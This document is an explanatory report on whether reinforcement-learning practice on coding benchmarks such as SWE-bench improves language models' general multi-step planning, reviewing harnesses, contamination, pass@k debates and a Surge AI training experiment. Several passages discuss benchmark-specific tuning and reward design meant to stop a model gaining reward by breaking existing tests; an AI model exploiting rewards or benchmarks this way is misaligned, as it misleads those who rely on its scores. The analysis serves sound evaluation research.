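# Does optimising language models for coding benchmarks improve multi-step planning in general?

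## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. When other software runs that text as commands, the model can also edit files, query databases and send messages. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and software-engineering benchmarks are important in these comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that model releases and leaderboards widely report scores on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, and that practitioners use those scores to choose models. Developers also train models on similar work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a shift towards training leading models inside coding sessions, with rewards for planning, running and debugging over many turns.

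Scores on coding benchmarks have climbed steeply. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model they tested solved 1.96% of its problems. By October 2026, the best agent that Dan and colleagues tested solved 99.4% of a revised version of SWE-bench's successor. It is much less clear whether the same models have become better at planning and carrying out long tasks unrelated to code.

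Two tasks illustrate the question. The first is fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepts a name that ends in an invisible line break. Fixing it means finding the faulty rule among many files, changing it, and making sure that ordinary names still pass. The second task is planning the launch of a new kettle. A small company has a launch date in March, a fixed budget, a factory that needs eight weeks' notice, a printer who needs the safety mark before printing the boxes, and a marketing manager who is away for half of February. Both tasks require putting steps in a sensible order and keeping track of what is already done. But a programmer can run the tests in minutes at almost no cost, while the launch plan may not be properly tested until the factory misses a delivery.

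### Agents, harnesses and scores

A model works on either task as an agent, running in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), summarises this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that determines its tools, prompts and control loop.

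For the Django bug, the harness might start by sending the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to search the repository for the word "username". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then outputs a command to open one of the files, and the loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or length. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is called the trajectory.

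*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for files and searches, lengthy standing instructions, and automatic compression of the conversation when it grows too long. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. Gaps that large seem to be uncommon. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses and found that switching harnesses usually changed the score little more than rerunning the same one did, though for some pairings of model and harness the difference reached 8 to 14 points.

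The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved when the model gets one attempt at each. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on each attempt at any task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. With eight attempts, the consistent agent still scores 50%, but the other scores about 0.4%. That difference matters for a task that can't be repeated, such as a kettle launch.

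### What the benchmark tasks consist of

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

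In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. It must return a patch, or set of edits. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must now pass. The other tests, of which the median task has 51, passed on the old code and must still pass, so they catch patches that break something else. The reference solution is the original human-written change, called the gold patch. On average, it edits 33 lines in 1.7 files, in a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines.

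The username bug, one of these tasks, appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the 500-task subset that human engineers had screened. Django's rule for usernames ended in a dollar sign, which in Python's pattern language also matches just before a final line break. The gold patch replaces the dollar sign with a stricter end marker in two places. The task needs very little planning, since nearly all of the difficulty lies in finding the rule and knowing how the dollar sign behaves. SWE-Bench Pro requires more planning because its reference solutions often span several files and its instructions list separate requirements.

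Two other families of benchmarks come up often. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a written goal, such as compiling a program or configuring a system, and an isolated computer environment, and a script checks whether the agent has achieved the goal (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative with database tools and a policy document, and talks to a customer simulated by another language model. It passes if it leaves the database in the one correct final state and tells the customer what they needed to know. An extension, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds telecom support tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

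### What multi-step planning includes

Planning in the sense that matters here has five parts, and both example tasks need all of them.

| Part | Username bug | Kettle launch |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the goal | Reproduce the fault, find the rule, change it, test it | Separate stock, packaging, publicity and budget |
| Ordering the steps | Reproduce the fault before editing anything | Get the safety mark before printing the boxes |
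| Tracking state | Know which files have changed and which tests have run | Know what money is committed and which replies are outstanding |
| Revising | An edit breaks another test, so try a narrower one | The factory slips by two weeks, so pay for air freight or move the date |
| Checking | Try a name with a line break and several ordinary names | Add up the quotes and compare arrival dates with the launch date |

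*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning more narrowly, as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and counts everything after that as execution. This definition suits a laboratory experiment but fits agents less well, because they often revise their plans as they go. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents that decide one step at a time, which react well but tend to be short-sighted, with agents that write a full plan at the start, which is brittle once a step goes wrong. Even with a good first plan, an agent will not finish the task if it cannot keep track of its commitments or change course.

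### Why a higher score need not mean better planning

To finish a long task, an agent has to plan, but it also has to know the relevant facts, carry out each step correctly, and check the result. Improvement in any of these abilities raises its score.

Knowledge is the simplest case. A model that already knows how Python treats the dollar sign can fix the username bug almost at once, but that knowledge doesn't help it with factory lead times.

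Execution is easier to underestimate. Sinha and colleagues isolated it by giving models both the plan and the knowledge. Each model had a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of an unbroken run by the fifteenth turn. Models that do reason first went much further, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps, so the weakness is partly one of an older generation. The arithmetic behind it still holds. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, then it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest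 task that it can finish with success rate s is about

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing about 138 steps. On a 50-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 61% to 78%, even if the plans are no better. Real agents can do better than these figures because they can notice and repair mistakes. They can also do worse, as Sinha and colleagues found that models that did not reason first made more errors when the conversation already contained earlier errors.

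Better verification can also raise a model's benchmark scores. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) further trained a coding model with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. Before this training, the model's failures on one benchmark of new software features were mostly near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The researchers compared records of its attempts from before and after the training, and saw the trained model carrying every requirement through to the end and testing its work against the specification. They concentrated on tasks that the model had newly solved, so their findings may not describe its behaviour in general.

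Better checking is partly better planning. Deciding whether to check, and what to check against, is part of planning in any field. Carrying out the check takes skills specific to the field. A programmer writes a test, for example, while a launch manager calls the factory. Benchmark scores don't measure these two abilities separately.

The harness also affects the score. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can take in at once and from whether information persists between sessions. A harness that summarises well can help a model complete a long task even if the model can take in little text at once, which raises the score without any change to the model.

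### Four ways to optimise for a benchmark

The crudest way to raise a benchmark score is to train on the benchmark's own problems or solutions. This contamination can be unintentional, because SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories that many model developers also use as training data. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the username task, the model reproduced details of the description and the gold patch word for word. Developers can check their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

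Such a screen does not catch training on tasks that only resemble the benchmark's. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) regard this practice as legitimate but show that it can badly distort comparisons between models. They examined 56 models and found that newer ones beat older ones with the same training compute by 7 points on a test of general knowledge and by 19 on school mathematics. When they gave every model the same practice material, the newer models' lead disappeared. Those were short question-and-answer tests from an earlier period, so the results are not direct evidence about agents in 2026. The practice is now common in agent training, where developers build repository and terminal tasks in the formats of the leading benchmarks.

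A developer can also tune the harness without changing the model, adjusting prompts, tools and retry rules until the score goes up. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an automated version of this on terminal tasks. On tasks held out from the tuning, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. *TransHarness* (2026) reports a method whose gains carried over to strong models in mature harnesses, so harness tuning can produce real improvement, though it evidently doesn't always.

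The last route is selection, in which the developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps whichever scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chat models by users' votes, and found that testing ten variants in private and keeping the best added about 100 rating points. The effect is probably smaller on coding benchmarks. Liu and Han cite repeated runs of unchanged agents on SWE-bench Verified, in which scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If the scores of ten equally good checkpoints varied that much by luck, the best would score about 2.3 points above the average. Mehta and colleagues ruled out selection in their own experiment by committing in advance to using the final checkpoint.

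Any of these counts as benchmark-specific tuning if it raises the score without a matching gain on unseen tasks that need the same ability. It is reasonable to suspect this when benchmark items have leaked. When a model has practised on similar tasks, it is an open question in each case, because the model may have learned the format, how to do the work, or some of both.

### Near transfer, far transfer and three hypotheses

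To find out, researchers test the model on something it did not practise. Near transfer is improvement on tasks of the trained kind under new conditions, such as another programming job or another harness. It does not always happen. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on trajectories from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Far transfer is improvement in a different domain, as when practice on repositories makes a model better at the kettle launch. Mehta and colleagues measured only near transfer, because all six of their test benchmarks consist of technical work at a computer, most of it coding. Some cases fall between the two. Customer service in τ-bench is a very different subject from programming, but the agent still acts by calling software tools with exact arguments, a skill that coding practice trains.

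Three hypotheses could explain a rise in coding scores. The benchmark-only hypothesis is that the gains are limited to the benchmark. It predicts that most of the improvement will disappear on private tasks of the same type that were written after the model's training ended.

The general-agent hypothesis is that coding practice improves agent work of every kind, because it trains habits such as tracking requirements and checking results. If this is right, a model given coding practice should draw up and carry out better launch plans than a copy of the same model given an equal amount of training without it.

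According to the common-cause hypothesis, planning really has improved alongside coding, but both gains come from something else, such as a larger model, better general data or longer reasoning. If so, a developer could leave out the coding practice and keep the gain in planning. Ordinary product releases cannot settle this. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision together, but this does not show whether coding practice contributed to the better reasoning.

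A single rise in score can reflect a mix of all three. Coding practice could also improve every sort of coding and nothing else, a result that none of the three hypotheses describes well. The gain would then hold up on new programming tasks, contrary to the benchmark-only hypothesis, but the kettle launch would go no better than before.

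## Why coding practice might or might not improve planning

Coding practice can help a model plan the kettle launch only if it changes something in the model that this planning also uses. Coding agents now get much of that practice through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a single training update shows what this method strengthens.

### One update on the username bug

The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, here four. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program then runs the hidden tests and gives each attempt a reward, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

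Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

| Attempt | What the model did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reproduced the fault, changed the rule in both places, tried several usernames | 1 | +1 |
| B | Changed both places from memory and tested nothing | 1 | +1 |
| C | Reproduced the fault and tested its work, but missed the second place | 0 | −1 |
| D | Edited the wrong file | 0 | −1 |

Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If only attempt A had passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

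The training software then adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in A and B becomes slightly more likely, and the text it wrote in C and D slightly less. The software ignores tool output, which the model did not write, and limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. If all the attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if a model solves a task 5% of the time, this would happen in 66% of groups of eight attempts, which is one reason they gave partial credit.

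The standard version of the method gives every action in an attempt the same advantage (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*). *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as a limitation because steps are not credited individually. Training reinforces attempt B's untested edit as much as A's careful checking, and penalises C's careful checking as much as D's blunder.

Over thousands of attempts, much of this noise should average out, leaving whatever turns up more often in successes than in failures. That probably includes useful habits, such as checking one's work and breaking a request into separate requirements. It probably also includes conventions of the benchmark, such as how long a typical fix is or which behaviour the hidden tests usually examine. The calculation doesn't distinguish habits that would help with a kettle launch from those that wouldn't.

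Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a small model on competition mathematics, and it developed a habit of beginning its answers with "Alright". When they made the original model start with the same word, its score on 120 hard problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from the full training. The word evidently steers the model towards a better way of working, even though it looks like a mannerism. Most of the full training's gain came from later choices, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it.

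### The case for transfer

Repository tasks give a model practice in breaking down problems, tracking state, recovering from errors and checking work. The ones that Mehta and colleagues used also hide the grading tests and supply no reference solution, so the agent must decide what to check and find its own evidence that the work is right. Someone managing a product launch is in much the same position. Mehta and colleagues conclude that their model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than knowledge of particular subjects. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They tested only technical tasks, so it is still a conjecture that the same holds for a product launch.

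Long coding tasks may also be better practice than short exercises. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, while training on each skill separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

Coding practice could also help more directly, because an agent can do a lot of other work by writing code. For the kettle, it could write a short program that counts back from the launch date to the last safe day for ordering, adds up the quotes, and shows how a two-week delay at the factory would affect the rest of the plan. The results would be only as reliable as the program's assumptions, and the agent would still need to find out facts such as the marketing manager's absence in February.

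Even a slight gain in general reliability could matter a lot on long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% lifts the success rate from about 37% to 61% at 100 steps, and from 0.7% to 8% at 500 steps. Repairing mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, and notices and fixes half of its mistakes without taking extra steps, has an effective rate of 99.5%.

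This argument supports transfer only if the other task includes the steps that improved. For example, forgetting fewer requirements would help with both coding and a phone call to the factory, but typing fewer faulty commands would not help with the call.

### Whether errors are independent

The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this on their running-total task by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at the hundredth turn. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became, and increasing model size did not prevent this. For models like these, pᵗ is too optimistic if p is measured over the first few steps.

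By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. But the record also left out the models' earlier reasoning, and that omission might explain the result equally well.

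*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, with both versions placed in identical situations partway through a task. The trained version chose the better next action in only 47% of situations in a programming task and 43% in a grid puzzle. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, the trained version did better in 67% and 66% of situations, respectively. After the wrong action, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original.

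Training had made the agent better at recovering from mistakes, but had not raised p in the formula. Better recovery would be useful to carry over to other work where mistakes can be corrected.

### The case against transfer

A programmer's mistakes are usually easy to fix. Tests give fast, exact pass-or-fail results, a command undoes a bad edit, and a written issue describes what should change. The launch has none of these advantages. If the printer produces 10,000 boxes without the safety mark, an agent that is good at noticing errors will catch the omission but will still need 10,000 new boxes.

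Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about financial and database operations. As training went on in their programming task, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. When they allowed the agents only a few turns, the trained agent's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original agent did better. An agent trained this way could be worse than the original at work where each step allows only one try.

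Better training might fix this. In the grid puzzle, where a program can calculate the best move from any position, rewarding each step accurately removed much of the weakness. On a tool-calling benchmark without such a calculation, methods that try to credit individual steps did not help when turns were short. A launch plan is more like the tool-calling benchmark. Zhu and colleagues had more success varying the number of turns allowed during training, so the problem may be the usual training method rather than reinforcement learning in general.

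Slow feedback is another obstacle. A developer can run eight attempts at the username bug in an afternoon, but nobody can launch the same kettle eight times from the same starting point and compare the sales. Transfer from code would be so valuable largely because direct practice at tasks like the launch is hard to arrange. But coding practice gives quick results, so it teaches little about acting well when the results are months away. It also teaches little about working out what a client wants when the specification already lists it.

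Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people make it a target. A developer who picks training tasks, harness settings and checkpoints by their SWE-Bench Pro scores will favour anything that raises those scores, including the conventions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Meta, says that agents which look strong on popular leaderboards can disappoint users. The work it cites dates from 2023 to 2025, so it mostly describes weaker agents than today's.

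Even real improvement across many fields would not prove that skills transfer between them, because developers may have trained models on all of those fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that how far this approach can go is a trillion-dollar question.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training can give a model any new ability, even in the field it practises. If the training only makes a model favour solutions it could already produce, coding practice cannot give it a planning ability it lacks, though it could still make the model use an existing one more reliably.

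The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The originals could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. The researchers concluded that training had concentrated probability on solutions the originals could already reach, and had lost some rarer ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same crossover in a later model, which gained 2.1 points on the first attempt and lost 3.4 points at 64 attempts.

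One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can guess the answer to a mathematics problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another model to check the reasoning and counted only answers with sound working. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original up to 1,024 attempts on two sets of competition problems. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of those the original models solved, so guessing is probably not the whole explanation.

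Guesswork matters less in programming, because a random program rarely passes its tests, but the two groups disagree there as well. Wen and colleagues found that a trained model kept its lead over the original on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Yue and colleagues found that the original models caught up on the same benchmark. They tested different models, so the answer seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

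Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, mostly supports the sceptics. He compared 20 released models with the models they started from, and split each gain into answering before the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the original never solved in eight tries. These newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when he reran them or read the solutions. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, most of them with almost no physics. But in all 16 cases where the original model had room to finish its answers, the trained one was right more often on physics, by about 3 points on average. Training can therefore make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach in a neighbouring subject, even if it adds few new solutions.

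In most of these experiments, the model writes one long answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that practice over many turns in an environment might do more, and later work on agents offers some support. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the original 77, a small gain that may be partly luck. On mathematics without the tool, both solved 84. *KARL* (2026) reports a bigger effect in agents that search for information, where the trained model achieved more in two attempts than the original did in sixteen.

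Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why agents might differ. They found that the original model would quite plausibly have taken most of the trained model's individual actions, but was far less likely to produce the whole sequence. If a task has 20 decisions and the original model gets each one right half the time, it can in principle already solve the task, but only about once in a million attempts. On tasks this long, making existing choices more likely is nearly the same as creating a new ability. This is especially true of a kettle launch, because it gets only one attempt.

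*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the question of whether training gives a model new abilities as unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the starting model. Training makes a model more consistent at tasks it can already do, and may produce new abilities near the limit of what it can do. In one example of a new ability, from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed every problem in a family of puzzles in 128 attempts each, then solved all of them after training in stages.

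### Combining skills from pretraining

Before agent training became common, debate about code's wider benefits focused mainly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers included a lot of source code in the training text, and researchers studied whether it improved reasoning in ordinary language as well as programming. But a model that predicts finished code doesn't run anything, see a test fail or change its plan. More recently, researchers have studied whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine the skills it gained in pretraining.

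In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Their model first learned a set of functions that alter strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the output of another. The trained model could handle combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only on tasks where the original model already does well, since these leave little room to show anything new. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports their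 argument with experiments in an artificial language, where the researchers knew all of the model's pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

The best theoretical case for far transfer is probably that a model could learn from coding practice to chain facts and actions in general. Pretraining already supplies facts relevant to a product launch, such as what a factory lead time is and why a box needs a safety mark. The model could then apply the general skill to planning the launch without ever having practised one.

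Other experiments suggest stricter conditions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small mathematical problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five problems only if the model had earlier imitated examples with two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained only on single functions, so a model seems to need practice in combining skills at some stage.

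Coding agents get plenty of practice at combining actions, but those actions are searches, edits and test runs, each of which returns a result within minutes. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the second task also had exact answers and simple operations that the model already knew. A launch requires the agent to combine estimates, promises and other people's decisions, some of which will prove wrong only after the money is spent.

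## Experiments that train on coding and test on other coding work

Near transfer is much easier to test than far transfer, because researchers can train a model on one set of programming tasks, test it on another kind and have a program mark the results. If coding practice didn't carry over even to other programming tasks, there would be little reason to expect it to help with a kettle launch. Such experiments have had mixed results. One of the most encouraging is the October 2026 experiment by Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI.

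### One training run on 1,700 tasks

The researchers started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters. According to the Kimi website, its developer had already optimised it for long software tasks, so the experiment shows the effect of further training on a specialised model.

Experts wrote the 1,700 training tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change a real repository, as in SWE-bench, but the request was a specification with separate requirements, such as handling edge cases, matching exact interfaces and keeping certain behaviour unchanged. The other 700 were terminal tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

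Training consisted of reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions to imitate. The model went through the tasks about once, making eight attempts at each. The reward for an attempt at a repository task was

R = K × (requested checks passed ÷ all requested checks),

where K is 1 if every test of existing behaviour still passes and 0 if any of them fails. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks a single existing test scores 0, so the model can't gain by sacrificing old features for new ones. Terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, and their reward is just the fraction of checks passed.

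Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. Under pass/fail scoring, if each attempt passes with probability q, all eight get the same reward with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, and the model then learns nothing from them. When q is 10%, that probability is 43%. Suppose instead that no attempt passes everything, but one satisfies 11 of the 12 checks and the other seven satisfy 6 each. With partial credit, the best attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success under pass/fail scoring, because the calculation divides by the spread of the rewards. If all eight attempts break an existing test, however, they all score zero and the model still learns nothing.

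### Scores before and after

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks, running each one once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
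| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Three of the intervals include zero, so those gains are not convincing individually. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete software systems, the trained model solved 5 tasks and the original solved 1. Pooling the benchmarks gives much stronger evidence. The researchers count Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once because version 4 is a revision of version 3. The pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0007).

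Two of the "before" scores come from public leaderboards. For DeepSWE, this makes the gain look smaller, since the original model scored 26.5% when the researchers ran it themselves. They didn't run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so differences in set-up could account for some of the 14.6-point gain. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled gain is still significant, though less clearly (p = 0.02).

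DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two later versions of Terminal-Bench appeared after Surge had collected its training tasks. The pooled gain on these newer benchmarks is also significant (p = 0.004), which is hard to explain if the training had only taught the model particular benchmark items. The gain was smallest on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format and harness closely resemble those used in training. If the model had mainly learned a format, the gain there would probably be among the largest. This argument is rough, because the benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement and some SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty.

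The gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon came in harnesses not used in training. The other four benchmarks ran in a harness much like the training one, so they provide little evidence about whether the improvement carries over to a different harness.

### Completeness, checking and planning

Mehta and colleagues compared trajectories from the two versions of the model on the same tasks and found four kinds of failure in the original that the trained version avoided.

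The first was losing track of a requirement. One task listed 20 requirements for a new feature in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. Number 18 asked for a tracking component with two methods, one to read its statistics and one to reset them. The original model built almost the whole feature, with a sound design, but wrote the two methods as functions outside the component. It passed 121 of the 137 tests and failed the 16 that required the methods to be in the component. The trained model put them in the right place and passed every test.

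Another common failure was testing too narrowly. In one task, default values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model handled and tested only the anonymous form. The trained model began its tests with the named example from the specification.

The original model also sometimes broke things it should have left alone. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components and judged the deletion harmless in its final review. The trained model noted what had to stay before editing anything, and kept both components.

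In the last kind of failure, the original model checked its work against its own mistaken assumption. It treated a two-dimensional equation as one-dimensional and tested its solver on data built on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair as an independent test, which exposed an instability.

Most of these improvements are in tracking requirements and checking the result. The original model usually had a workable approach already. Of its 83 failed DeepSWE runs, 59% passed at least four-fifths of the tests for the new feature, and 84% broke nothing that worked before. An agent with a badly wrong plan would rarely pass so many tests.

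There are a few signs of better planning in the narrower sense of choosing and ordering steps. One SWE-Marathon task was to write a program to decompress files, in an environment with no compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote a compressor to create test files. Building a missing tool before the main job is a planning decision that is useful in many fields.

The trained model also took fewer steps. Its median run on DeepSWE took 98 steps, compared with 150 before training, and its median run on Terminal-Bench 3 took 78 instead of 102. The model may have chosen more direct routes, which would be better planning, or made fewer mistakes that needed correcting. Mehta and colleagues didn't sort the steps by purpose, so their figures don't separate these explanations.

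### How far the result can be trusted

Mehta and colleagues read only trajectories from newly solved tasks, so they could have missed bad habits that the training introduced, which are more likely to appear in tasks that only the original model solved. With only one run per benchmark, some of the new successes must also be luck. They link each improvement to the reward, noting for instance that the model lost part of its score for every requirement it dropped. This explanation is plausible, but they tried only one reward.

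They also did only one training run and had no comparison set of tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the expert-written specifications mattered or whether cheaper tasks would have worked as well. Other results suggest that gains this large are not guaranteed. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe built on public data, in which reinforcement learning on coding-agent tasks added 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The Amazon model had already been trained to imitate more than half a million coding-agent examples, which may have left it less to learn, but Kimi K2.7 Code was already a coding specialist too.

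Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found even less improvement in a smaller study, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts from four harnesses. The average gain in those harnesses was 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on how they calculated the advantages, and there was no significant gain in a fifth, unfamiliar harness. The model solved only about 6% of tasks before training and learned from just 183 tasks, so the result may mostly show that a weak model needs more training than that.

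Mehta and colleagues left eight of the trained model's Terminal-Bench 3 runs out of the score because the harness caused them to fail. Counting them as failures lowers the result slightly, from 12.1% to 10.8%.

The company's commercial interest is a bigger concern, because the experiment is in effect a test of its own product. Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%* describes how Surge AI has experts define success on a customer's tasks, for use in both evaluation and reinforcement learning. The researchers guarded against some bias by reporting every benchmark they ran, but they reported improvement only on external benchmarks. In an article about an earlier experiment, Surge itself recommended comparing this with improvement on unused tasks from the training collection, to judge how much of a gain is specialisation.

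None of the six benchmarks includes a task where the finished product is a set of tests for someone else's program. Other researchers have found that transfer fails on this kind of task.

### When practice at fixing bugs makes other work worse

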